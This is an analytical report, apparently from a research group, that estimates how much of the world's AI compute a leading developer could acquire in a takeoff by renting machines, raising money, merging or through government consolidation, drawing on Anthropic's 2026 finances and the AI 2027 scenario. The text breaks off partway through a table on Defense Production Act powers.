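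A developer can also easily lose compute that it rents short-term. SpaceX competes with Anthropic, and SpaceX's amended prospectus of June 1 gave their first agreement an initial term of three months. Elon Musk said the deal was short-term "because we might need the compute back" (Malik 2026, *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*). Under the current terms, SpaceX could give notice on the first agreement in January 2027 and have the machines back by early April.

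A takeoff would give SpaceX a reason to end the agreements. If Anthropic's models improved much faster than everyone else's, SpaceX's own lab would need more compute to keep up, and the rented machines would be helping its rival. SpaceX would lose more than a third of its revenue by ending the agreements, unless it found another tenant. It could also threaten to end them unless Anthropic paid a higher rent, shared its profits or gave SpaceX access to its models.

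Anthropic can leave too, and it plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that comes online. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to give up the SpaceX machines first. If it does so in 2027, some of its new capacity will replace those machines, and its share will rise more slowly than you would expect from its contracts.

### Paying others to give up compute

A developer could not reach half of the world's compute by renting only idle machines and those with expiring leases. It would have to get the rest from companies that are using their machines or have contracts for them. Such a company has reason to accept an offer if the payment is worth more to it than using the compute itself and keeping any advantage it would lose by strengthening a competitor.

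SpaceX found the payment worthwhile. Reuters reported that SpaceX had moved its own training to Colossus 2 and was ready to rent out Colossus 1, according to The Insider's *Anthropic договорилась о сделке со SpaceX Илона Маска*, a Russian news report. SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public, and a customer paying $15 billion a year made its AI business look much stronger. The companies made the deal despite their rivalry, though Musk had called Anthropic a threat to Western civilization as recently as February.

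Other labs could also rent their chips to the leader if they fall behind. A lab with few paying customers might earn more this way than by training another model that few people want. But a lab that still expects to catch up needs its compute, and the leader's success would make catching up more urgent. When SpaceX first rented out Colossus 1, it kept its newest machines and the right to take back the older ones.

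The hyperscalers hold most of the world's AI compute, and they have mixed motives. Google, Amazon and Microsoft own parts of Anthropic and sell its models, but they also compete with it. They may put their own needs first. Anthropic's prospectus also warned that they may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs, which could help them compete against it, as Forlini reported. A company trying to buy compute quietly from Google for a takeoff would be showing its plans to the owner of a rival lab.

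They have still sold Anthropic a lot of compute. Their stakes in Anthropic gain value when it does well, and take-or-pay contracts give them a customer for years. An existing contract also binds the seller, so it can't easily take the promised machines away when its own lab wants them. The conflict matters mainly for large new sales. Google owns more compute than anyone else in the world, but it already rents from SpaceX and is looking for more. It would have to cut back its own search, advertising or AI products to supply Anthropic with several million more H100e.

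Hyperscalers would be more likely to give up their least valuable work, since the leader could offer more than some of their programs earn. But the price would rise as the leader rented more, because the additional machines would have to come from more valuable work. It might reach something like the $25–50 million per megawatt that Patel gives for most new compute.

Ordinary tenants are easier to persuade to give up their machines. Suppose a software company pays $12 million per megawatt a year on an old contract, and the leader offers $29 million, the minimum that Anthropic pays SpaceX. If its landlord allows it, the company could sublet its machines to the leader and earn $17 million per megawatt a year. If not, the landlord could pay the company to leave and rent to the leader directly. The company might still refuse if it has promised its own customers a service that runs on those machines.

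Neoclouds short of money are another source of compute. In October, Musk wrote that lenders had almost stopped funding companies without large revenue from something other than AI data centers, and he predicted that many neoclouds would fail. He competes with them to rent out compute, so his forecast isn't neutral. If he is right, the leader could take over some failing companies' leases cheaply, but some of the neoclouds' new sites would never get built, including sites the leader may be counting on.

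### What rival bids would do to the price

Other labs would bid against the leader for existing machines, as they would for new chips. Owners can take the highest offer, so the leader would have to pay at least what its strongest competitor would offer.

To go from 12% to half of a fixed stock of 40 million H100e, a developer would need about 15 million more. Renting those would cost about $400 billion a year at $3.06 an hour each, the lowest price that Anthropic could be paying SpaceX. Competing bids would raise that cost a lot. In 2026, rents rose by 35% to 160% while OpenAI and Anthropic together gained perhaps seven percentage points of the world's compute, going by Epoch AI's steady-growth path. Other demand also pushed rents up, but a single developer trying to gain 38 points would probably raise them far more.

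If bids doubled the price, the $400 billion would become $800 billion. Only tenants whose leases were ending would have to pay the new price, and they might leave. Tenants with long contracts would keep paying their old rent, which protects rivals such as OpenAI, which has signed multi-year contracts with several cloud companies.

If the leader bid up the price of compute, it would also pay the higher price on the machines it already rents short-term. SpaceX, for example, could give notice, ask Anthropic for double the current rate, and rent to Google or OpenAI if Anthropic refused. At that rate, Anthropic would pay $74 billion a year for compute it already had. A developer that bids up the market before locking in its own leases could therefore spend much more without gaining any share.

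A rival lab would be the hardest compute holder to buy out. If it earned half of Anthropic's best figure of $50 million per megawatt, it would want at least $25 million per megawatt to break even, and more to make up for the customers it would lose for good. During a takeoff, it would also be giving up its chance of catching up, which might be worth more to it than any rent. Its investors might be more willing to accept an offer if they thought it had already lost.

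The table gives rough estimates of how much of the world's AI compute a leading developer could add by renting existing machines, starting now, if it paid generously and bid against other labs. The estimates are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Source | Within 3 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Idle machines | 1% | 1–2% |
| Leases that other tenants let go | 1% | 2–4% |
| Labs and cloud companies that agree to give up compute | 0–2% | 2–4% |
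| Total | 2–4% | 5–10% |

The three-month total is close to what Anthropic did in 2026, when it rented perhaps 2–3% of the world's compute from SpaceX within about four months of the first deal. The twelve-month total assumes that one or two more large holders do what SpaceX did. If Google, Microsoft or Amazon handed over a large part of its machines, the developer could gain much more, but none of them has shown any sign of wanting to. Without a sale or a government order, the developer would have to outbid thousands of users, most of whom have contracts longer than a year.

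## Paying for compute and what Anthropic's 2026 shows

Anthropic could afford to rent SpaceX's machines at about twice the usual price because its revenue had grown much faster than its compute bill. A developer in a takeoff would hope to do the same on a larger scale. Better models would bring in revenue, the revenue would attract investors and lenders, and their money would pay for more chips. Those chips would help the developer build even better models.

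### How long the loop takes

A better model can raise sales within weeks. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, so the company earns more as soon as they use more. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Understanding AI, 2026).

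Raising money takes months. Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. Lenders can commit money sooner, before the revenue exists. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centers in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind that plan, and lenders agreed to much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

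Turning money into compute takes longest. Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In its largest 2025–26 project, for Google TPUs, lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. They will probably have paid out about 70% of it by summer 2027, about 20 months after the announcement. Training a new model then takes a few more months.

A developer takes about a year and a half to two years to get from a better model to the compute that the model's sales pay for. It can shorten this by borrowing against expected revenue, as Anthropic did, or by renting machines that are already running, if anyone has them to spare.

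### What a gigawatt costs

Nscale and Lambda have recently rented out capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips for about $16 million per megawatt a year, or $16 billion per gigawatt, according to 22V Research's *Back Data Infrastructure / Commodities* (2026). A Norwegian deal was cheaper, at $10 billion over six years for 133 MW, or about $12.5 million per megawatt a year, according to Park's *Anthropic’s $965B IPO Path Runs Through Seven Compute Corridors Across Three Continents* (2026). Bloomberg named Anthropic as the tenant, but Anthropic declined to comment.

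Loans for Anthropic's projects suggest that a gigawatt of compute costs about $45 billion to build. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for slightly more than 1 GW of TPU systems and $15.2 billion for 1.43 GW of data centers, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt for the data centers. The estimate is rough because it leaves out the builders' own money, which would raise it, and treats the TPU systems as exactly 1 GW, when their extra capacity would lower it. Epoch AI's separate estimate is similar, at $44 billion. Nvidia's Rubin systems alone cost about $40 billion per gigawatt, so a site that uses them would cost around $50 billion per gigawatt.

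A developer can save money by leasing the chips and the building separately, an approach Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct. If five years of rent repaid the whole $34.5 billion at 5.75% interest, the chips would cost about $8 billion per gigawatt a year. 22V Research estimates that a building with power costs about $2 billion per gigawatt a year. The total, about $10 billion before electricity and staff, is well below the $16 billion for a finished service.

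Epoch AI expects the world's spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. At $45 billion per gigawatt, that would build about 22 GW. The table shows what a developer would need to get a large share of that capacity.

| Part of the year's new compute | Capacity | Cost to build | Rent per year, once it all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 7 GW | $330 billion | $120 billion |
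| Half | 11 GW | $500 billion | $180 billion |
| 69%, enough to go from 12% to half of the world's compute in a year | 15 GW | $690 billion | $245 billion |

If the world instead added the 30 GW that Dylan Patel expects for 2026, all these figures would be about a third higher.

Renting half of the new compute would cost 2.6 times Anthropic's revenue each year, which was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter. The bill would build up gradually, though. If the capacity opened evenly over twelve months, the first year's rent would be only about $90 billion, which Anthropic could pay from its savings.

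The $500 billion is a bigger problem. Data center owners would have to spend it before they collected much rent, relying on the developer's promise to pay for the next five years or so. Most such spending now comes from hyperscalers, whose capital spending already takes up most of their operating profits. To give one developer half of the year's new compute, they would have to give up much of what they are building for themselves and their other customers.

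### Anthropic's revenue and its compute share

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from $1.16 billion to $16.29 billion. Its spending on compute grew less than fourfold, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

The ratio improved so much because Anthropic had ordered its compute long before the customers arrived. Its capacity couldn't grow with demand, so the same machines handled the extra sales. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half, at most 27% of the compute bill. Tom's Hardware reports that this left Anthropic 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier, and that 66 of those 85 cents remained after marketing and partner fees.

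Compute share is harder to work out, because Anthropic doesn't publish its capacity. The table starts from OpenAI's estimate of 1.4 GW and converts the plans that The Indian Express reported, along with Patel's higher forecast for 2026, under three assumptions:

- Anthropic started with 1.19 million H100e, Epoch AI's median.
- The compute its fleet gets from each watt rises by a third every year, about what OpenAI's plans imply.
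- The world had 16 million H100e at the end of 2025, and its stock grows either 2.5-fold or threefold a year.

| Date and scale | Anthropic's compute (H100e) | Share if the world grows 2.5-fold | Share if the world grows threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, 1.4 GW | 1.2 million | 7% | 7% |
| End of 2026, 3.5 GW | 4.0 million | 10% | 8% |
| End of 2026, 5 GW | 5.7 million | 14% | 12% |
| End of 2027, 7 GW | 10.6 million | 11% | 7% |
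| End of 2027, 10 GW | 15.1 million | 15% | 10% |

Anthropic's share of the world's AI compute therefore probably rises by one to seven percentage points in a year of record revenue growth. Doubling its power in 2027 would barely raise that share further, because the rest of the world is also adding chips quickly.

Anthropic's spending helps narrow the range for 2026. In the third quarter it paid $5.0 billion for short-term compute and $4.9 billion for the rest. If the short-term compute cost $29 million per megawatt a year, the lowest rate Anthropic could be paying SpaceX, and the rest cost $10–15 million, it used 2–2.7 GW on average. If its capacity grew as fast as its compute spending, which Epoch AI estimates is growing fourfold a year, it would have 3.4–4.5 GW at the end of December, or roughly 8–13% of the world's AI compute.

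### Whether money or supply was the limit

Money didn't limit Anthropic in 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that by the end of June the company had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. That would rent 8 GW of Rubin capacity for a year. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said in September that finding enough compute was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress", and he blamed a shortage of power and labor. Anthropic also paid SpaceX twice the usual price, which it would hardly have done if it could have bought more compute from anyone else.

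But Anthropic's earlier finances help explain the shortage. It had to order most of its 2026 capacity in 2025, when it earned $4.6 billion. To have 10 GW by now, it would have had to promise suppliers $100–160 billion a year, and few lenders would have believed that promise. Amodei was also worried about ordering too much, and said in December that predicting demand meant working inside a "cone of uncertainty".

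A developer's share of compute at the start of a takeoff depends on what it could afford, and was willing to order, a year or two before. If a takeoff began in 2028, the leader would start with the compute it ordered in 2026 and 2027, and a sudden jump in its income would mostly pay for chips that arrive in 2029 or 2030.

Revenue also doesn't always keep pace with spending on compute. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute bill rose 77% from the second quarter, while revenue rose only 47%, to $16.96 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Revenue per dollar of compute fell to about $1.71, partly because renting machines short-term is so expensive. Understanding AI says demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, may be close to its limit. Thezvi thinks the company's models had fallen behind its competitors' for a few months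 and expects growth to pick up again after the September release of Claude Opus 5.5.

### Where the money came from

Anthropic's listing was the largest in history. Two days before trading began, it planned to offer 825 million shares at $70–78 each, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It and its founders sold 980 million shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, a third more than planned. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

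Anthropic itself received about $79.4 billion of the proceeds, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. It also sold $26 billion of shares privately to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon. The banks that ran the offering can buy another $12.2 billion of shares, according to Moran (2026), *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. Excluding that option, Anthropic raised about $105 billion, enough to build 2.3 GW, or about a tenth of the compute the world adds in a year.

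Loans against chips could eventually raise more money than selling shares. In these deals, a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the debt. Anthropic doesn't need the cash to buy the chips, and the lenders can take them if Anthropic stops paying. The first deal, called Big Sky, raised about $35 billion for Google TPUs, which Broadcom helps to make. On October 26, Broadcom announced another deal for $63 billion.

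If Anthropic stops paying rent in the $63 billion deal, the lenders can sell the equipment, and Broadcom must make up the difference if the sale brings in less than 72.5% of the money still owed. For example, if $50 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay about $16 billion and the lenders would lose about $14 billion. Broadcom could lose up to $43 billion in this deal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), and up to $29 billion in Big Sky.

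Broadcom's support makes the borrowing much cheaper. In Big Sky, the largest group of lenders with a guarantee gets 5.75% interest, while those without one get 8.5%. The gap overstates the guarantee's value, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. Google gives similar support to the data centers that Fluidstack leases for Anthropic. At one of them, Lake Mariner, the debt still carries 7.75% interest, perhaps because lenders worry about construction delays.

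Suppliers also fund Anthropic directly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion and may add $15 billion, and that Google has invested about $23 billion and promised $20 billion more if Anthropic meets certain targets. In April, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more, and Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* (2026). Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay rent on its chips. The loan carries 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, and can convert into shares at a 15% discount.

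Critics call these deals circular, because the supplier's money comes back to it as sales. The deals help a developer grow faster than its own credit would allow, since a supplier will take risks on a customer that an ordinary lender wouldn't. But much of the money is only for that supplier's hardware and arrives when the hardware does, so it can't make chips arrive sooner. The deals also concentrate risk, because if Anthropic failed, Broadcom would face large claims and lose one of its biggest customers at the same time. The TPUs would also be harder than Nvidia chips to lease to someone else, because fewer customers can use them.

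### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments run from $517 billion to $900.9 billion. Anthropic's first public prospectus left the total blank, so journalists added up the deals in different ways. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives the lowest figure. Reuters found almost the same amount in an earlier draft of the prospectus, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Forlini gave a range of $542–567 billion, and Tom's Hardware calculated about $800 billion. Anthropic published its own totals, including the $900.9 billion figure, in the amended prospectuses of November 2 and November 10.

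| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $517–518 billion | Compute deals signed in 11 months, or spending planned over a decade in the earlier draft |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements made since the end of 2025, plus an estimated $125–150 billion for TPU capacity due in 2028–2031 |
| $782–807 billion | Every deal named in the first public prospectus, including the same TPU estimate, chip leases with Broadcom and the most that Anthropic could pay SpaceX |
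| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases through 2045, including $213.8 billion that depends on conditions or that someone can cancel |
| $900.9 billion | The same, updated eight days later |

Anthropic's totals leave out capacity with no fixed price, which would add $150–175 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). The $800 billion total includes some of that capacity, so the like-for-like gap between it and Anthropic's total is wider than the simple difference, at about $240 billion or more. Leases that the first prospectus didn't describe and deals signed since then probably account for most of the gap.

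The payment dates matter more for compute share than the total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and expects $451.6 billion of the costs to fall before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The $70.7 billion is about 1.8 times its third-quarter spending rate, which fits its aim of doubling capacity in 2027.

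After that, the commitments average about $117 billion a year through 2030. At $10–16 billion per gigawatt, they would pay for 7 to 12 GW, plus a few more from the capacity with no fixed price. Patel expects the world to have over 200 GW by the end of 2028. Anthropic's signed contracts are therefore too small to maintain even its present share of the world's compute through 2030. To keep that share, it will have to sign far more, and each new order will take a year or more to arrive.

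### OpenAI's larger budget

OpenAI bought compute more aggressively than Anthropic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent about $19 billion in the first nine months of the year. If Anthropic's spending keeps growing fourfold a year, it will spend about $33 billion in 2026, or two-thirds of OpenAI's budget, up from a reported 42% in 2025. Part of the catch-up comes from the higher price of short-term compute, so Anthropic's capacity has probably grown less than its spending.

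Investors and analysts have disagreed about whether OpenAI or Anthropic was wiser. In December 2025, Amodei complained that some companies were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened because of its heavy spending, while Anthropic had a reputation for discipline. OpenAI was telling investors that its lead in compute was an advantage, and the newsletter writer taekim concluded in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Altman had probably been right. OpenAI has since put off its own listing until next year.

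A rough calculation supports some of Anthropic's caution. It paid perhaps $2.5 billion extra in the third quarter to rent at twice the normal price, a rate of $10 billion a year. A single gigawatt that it ordered and didn't need would cost $16 billion a year for five years or longer. But the calculation leaves out sales lost by turning customers away, which may have cost Anthropic more than the extra rent, since each dollar it spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026 brought in almost $7 of revenue.

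OpenAI's bolder approach hasn't sharply raised its share either. Even the 12 GW that Epoch AI inferred from OpenAI's plans for 2027 would give it only 14–20% of the world's compute. Both OpenAI and the more cautious Anthropic have grown fast, but neither has come near half.

### If investors balk

In the weeks before Anthropic's listing, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell more than 11%, and analysts blamed worries about AI financing. Investors still paid more than Anthropic had asked. They have been less keen on the companies that build data centers. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter was an early investor in Anthropic, said in the week of the listing that he had cut his holdings in AI infrastructure. That's a problem for the loop because someone has to own the buildings and chips that a developer rents.

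Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, since lenders backed Anthropic when it was much smaller. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone hope to finance more than 20 GW for the leading labs by 2028 in the same way. At the price of the first deal, those chips would cost about $690 billion, which the labs would have to share.

Getting half of the world's new compute in a single year would take about $380 billion of chips for one developer. If suppliers had to guarantee about three-quarters of that, as Broadcom does, they would be risking about $280 billion on that developer. Nvidia's biggest promise so far, for OpenAI's Ohio campus, is up to $105 billion. Other companies would be borrowing at the same time. In the week Anthropic published its prospectus, Meta was trying to raise as much as $95 billion and SpaceX signed an equipment lease worth about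 $40 billion.

A leading developer could raise enough money to grow as fast as chips and power allow this year or next, but probably not enough to take half of the new compute, unless its results led lenders to take far bigger risks than they have so far.

### If demand falls

Anthropic must make many of its payments regardless of its sales, while most of its customers can leave at short notice. At the end of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, according to Kahn. Five customers account for a quarter of its revenue, and nearly half comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell competing models. Amodei said early this year that if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, "then you go bankrupt".

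The listing has made that less likely for now. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $68 billion a year and about a fifth still went to partners and marketing, the remaining $55 billion would be $16 billion less than its compute commitments in the first year and about $62 billion a year less after that. Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, investments and credit in September and raised about $105 billion in November, so it could cover the gap through 2030. If its revenue halved, the money would run out around the end of 2029. In both cases, salaries and interest would make the money run out sooner, and cancelling the contracts it has the right to cancel would make it last longer.

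A bid for half of the world's new compute would remove most of that cushion. It would add about $180 billion a year of rent for five years or so, a total roughly equal to everything Anthropic has already committed to through 2045. If revenue stayed flat, the company would run out of money a little over a year after all the machines were running. Its managers and the suppliers who guaranteed the debt would have to be nearly certain that revenue would multiply. A developer could justify that bet only with evidence that its models were improving much faster than its competitors', and it would have to share that evidence with lenders.

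### If the best models stay internal

A developer might keep its best models for its own research, either to stay ahead or because it doesn't yet trust them with customers. Those models would bring in no direct revenue. After the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Delays like that would hold back revenue just when the developer needed money for chips.

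A developer has good reasons to accept the delay. Keeping a model internal makes it harder to copy. Anthropic estimates that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms, probably including other labs that trained their models on Claude's answers. A strong internal model also writes code and finds ways to run the products more cheaply. In September, Claude made 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code. Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through a mix of lower prices and better efficiency.

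A developer can keep selling older models while it uses the best ones itself, and most of its compute already goes to research. If Anthropic had withdrawn every product in the first half of 2026, including free access to Claude, it would have lost all its revenue and freed at most about a third of its compute. That would have increased its research compute by up to about half. A developer that withholds only its newest model loses much less revenue, at least until a competitor sells a better one.

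Secrecy would hurt a developer most during a fast takeoff. Its existing products would still bring in money, but their growth would slow, and lenders financing hundreds of billions of dollars of chips would want to see the progress that justified the loans. Showing them results would alert competitors, who could then bid for the same chips, but a developer that hid its results would have to pay for compute from its existing earnings and savings.

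## Mergers, parent companies and government consolidation

A developer that is short of cash can use its own shares to buy or merge with a company that already has AI chips. A lab that is part of a larger company, as Google DeepMind is, can get machines that its parent uses for other things. A government could also order companies to give compute to the leading developer. Any of these routes could give the developer many running machines at once, whereas a developer that rents has to persuade owners and tenants one by one.

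### What a buyer gets

A company that buys a cloud provider gets its chips, buildings, grid connections and staff, along with its debts and contracts. Customers who have reserved machines keep them until their contracts end, so at first the buyer can use only the idle ones. The buyer also may not fully own the chips. Epoch AI notes that outside investors own part of some AI data centers, including some of SpaceX's, and that chips can serve as collateral for loans. Lenders often have the right to demand repayment when a company is sold.

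CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had 850 MW of active data centers, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e in 1.9 GW. At the same ratio, CoreWeave would have about 780,000 H100e, or 5% of the 16 million in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. A developer that started with 12% of the world's AI compute would have 17% if it could use all of CoreWeave's.

But CoreWeave rents its machines to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and others. If its contracts last five years and end at an even rate, a fifth of the machines become available each year, and the buyer gains only about one percentage point in the first year. Buying every neocloud wouldn't give the developer a dominant share either. If neoclouds and other rental companies hold about 12% of the world's AI compute, the developer would reach 24% after all their customers had left.

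A bankrupt neocloud would be a better target. Under US bankruptcy law, it could drop contracts with the court's approval, leaving customers with only a claim for damages. A buyer could then get the machines without having to serve the existing customers. But the lenders would want the highest price, so other labs and cloud companies could bid too.

### How long a deal takes

In the United States, companies must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before they close most large deals. They must also notify the European Commission if they have enough sales in the EU.

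| Stage | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Before filing | A few weeks to prepare the forms | Often months of talks with the Commission |
| First review | 30 days, or 15 in a bankruptcy sale | 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer concessions |
| In-depth review | Often most of a year while the companies hand over documents, plus 30 days | 90 working days, or up to 125 with extensions |
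| If the regulator objects | It has to ask a court to stop the deal | It can prohibit the deal, and the companies can appeal |

Deals that raise no regulatory concerns can close two to four months after signing. A full EU review takes 115 to 160 working days, or five and a half to eight months, not counting the talks beforehand. Contested deals can take longer. Nvidia announced in September 2020 that it would buy the chip designer Arm, the FTC sued to block the deal in December 2021, and the companies abandoned it two months later.

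The buyer can't take control of the other company's machines until the merger review ends. It can usually rent them on ordinary terms in the meantime, so a developer in a hurry would lease the machines first and negotiate the purchase while using them.

### Three deals

SpaceX announced in February 2026 that it had bought xAI, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Elon Musk controlled both companies, which made it much easier to agree on a price and close quickly. The merger didn't raise xAI's share of the world's AI compute, because xAI was already using the Colossus machines. It gave xAI a richer parent, but one that could also find better-paying uses for the chips. Three months later, SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

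SpaceX has also used compute to attract a company it wanted to buy. Epoch AI reports that xAI agreed to share Colossus with Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, so that they could develop models together. The deal gave SpaceX an option to buy Cursor, and it later bought the company.

In July 2025, CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner that was already leasing data centers to it, for about $9 billion in shares. The deal would have given CoreWeave control of about 1.3 GW of power and saved it more than $10 billion in future rent, but it would have added few, if any, AI chips. CoreWeave had offered a fixed number of its own shares, whose price fell after the announcement, and Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down on October 30. A developer in a takeoff would probably have rising shares to offer, but data center owners would also ask for a higher price.

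Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced in December 2025 that it would buy Intersect for $4.75 billion in cash plus debt. Intersect develops power plants and data centers side by side and expected to have 10.8 GW of power running or in development by 2028. Buying such a developer is a good way for a rich company to avoid waiting for a grid connection, but turning the power into compute takes years.

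None of these deals gave a developer many more running chips. A merger of two labs would, but their combined share would still be far below half of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% at the end of 2025. Even if Google, the largest owner, merged with the second-largest, the combined company would own less than half.

### Moving machines inside Google

Google can give its own lab, DeepMind, more compute without finding a seller or going through a merger review. Its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said that about half of its computing capacity in 2025 would go to Google Cloud, and Google expected that share to be just over half in 2026. DeepMind shares the rest with recommender systems, AI features in Search and other products.

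DeepMind's compute, an estimated 46% of Google's running machines, spans both halves because Cloud also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. If Gemini for business customers accounts for 10 of those 46 points, DeepMind's other work takes 36% of the machines, other internal products take 14%, and outside cloud customers take 40%. The 10 points are a guess, which affects only the middle rows of the table.

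| Machines DeepMind gets | Part of Google's running machines | Share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| What it had at the end of 2025 | 46% | 10% |
| Plus half of those used for other internal products | 53% | 11% |
| Plus all of those used for other internal products | 60% | 13% |
| Plus half of those rented to outside customers | 80% | 17% |
| Plus all of those rented to outside customers | 100% | 22% |

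DeepMind could therefore slightly more than double its share without any new chips. The last row assumes that Google had about 3.5 million H100e running. Epoch AI's simpler estimate of 4 million gives a maximum share of 25%.

Google could move its internal machines fastest, probably within days or weeks if the work they are doing can pause. DeepMind's models already run on TPUs, so DeepMind wouldn't have to adapt its software to most of these machines. Recommender systems have to answer users quickly, and the machines that run them may be spread over many sites, so they would suit small experiments and copies of a model working as researchers better than one big training run.

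Google could lose a lot of money by taking machines from advertising. It earned nearly $300 billion from advertising in 2025, and AI systems choose many of the advertisements and videos it shows. Google could go back to smaller recommender models and lose only part of that income. But the entire move would add only about three percentage points to DeepMind's share, and it would cut the income that pays for Google's new chips.

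Outside customers use far more compute, but they have contracts, and Anthropic's alone is worth at least $114.5 billion. If Google took back the machines, it would lose that revenue, probably owe damages and hurt a company it partly owns. It might still be tempted, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all rent from Google, and every machine it took from them would raise DeepMind's share and lower a competitor's.

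Google would more likely stop renewing Cloud customers' contracts and send new chips to DeepMind, but it would take a year or more for this to change DeepMind's share much. So far, Google has protected its customers by renting extra compute from SpaceX rather than taking machines from Cloud.

### Meta's division

Meta has fewer obstacles because it has no cloud customers to move. By outside estimates, it split its compute about evenly between its AI lab and its recommender systems in mid-2025. Meta then made the lab a much higher priority. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute", and Epoch AI thinks the lab's share of Meta's compute has probably grown since.

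Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, and perhaps 1.8 million of them were running. If the lab had taken all of them, its share of the world's AI compute would have risen from 6% to about 11%. But almost all of Meta's revenue, about $200 billion in 2025, comes from advertising. Epoch AI thinks recent improvements in Meta's recommender systems could easily be worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

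AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected in 2025 that the share of AI compute used to develop advanced AI would rise from about 30% at both companies in 2024 to 90% at Google and 80% at Meta by the end of 2027. Google's lab would then have 16% of the world's AI compute. Google looks unlikely to reach 90%, because in 2026 it planned to keep just over half of its machines for Cloud, and some of its customer contracts run into the 2030s.

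### The consolidation plan in AI 2027

In the scenario *AI 2027*, the White House draws up plans in August 2027 in case China threatens the lead of OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company where AI systems now do most of the research. One plan is to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to take data centers from trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, while its Chinese rival has 10%. In the slower of the scenario's two endings, the government carries out this plan by having the trailing companies sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

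The 30-point jump depends on how concentrated compute is by then. In the forecast, the four trailing American labs have 45% of the world's compute at the end of 2027, so the government would need to move two-thirds of their compute to the leader. At the end of 2025, the four labs behind OpenAI had only 27%. Giving OpenAI all of it would have raised its share to 38%, and the other 12 points needed to reach 50% would have had to come from cloud customers, advertising systems and everyone else.

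The US government could create a dominant developer through consolidation, since American hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute. China's government couldn't, because Chinese companies own just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). In the scenario, China starts sending 80% of its new AI chips to a single site in mid-2026, and by August 2027 the site has 60% of the country's AI compute. Even a government that can give such orders takes over a year to get that far when it relies mostly on new chips.

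### What the Defense Production Act permits

Congress let four of the Act's seven titles expire in 1953, including the one that allowed the government to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The other three were still in effect in June 2025, according to GAO (2025), Congress's auditor.

| Power | What the president can do | Could it move compute? |
|---|---|---|
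| Priority (Title I) | Make companies accept defense orders and fill them first | Yes, for new chips and cloud services |
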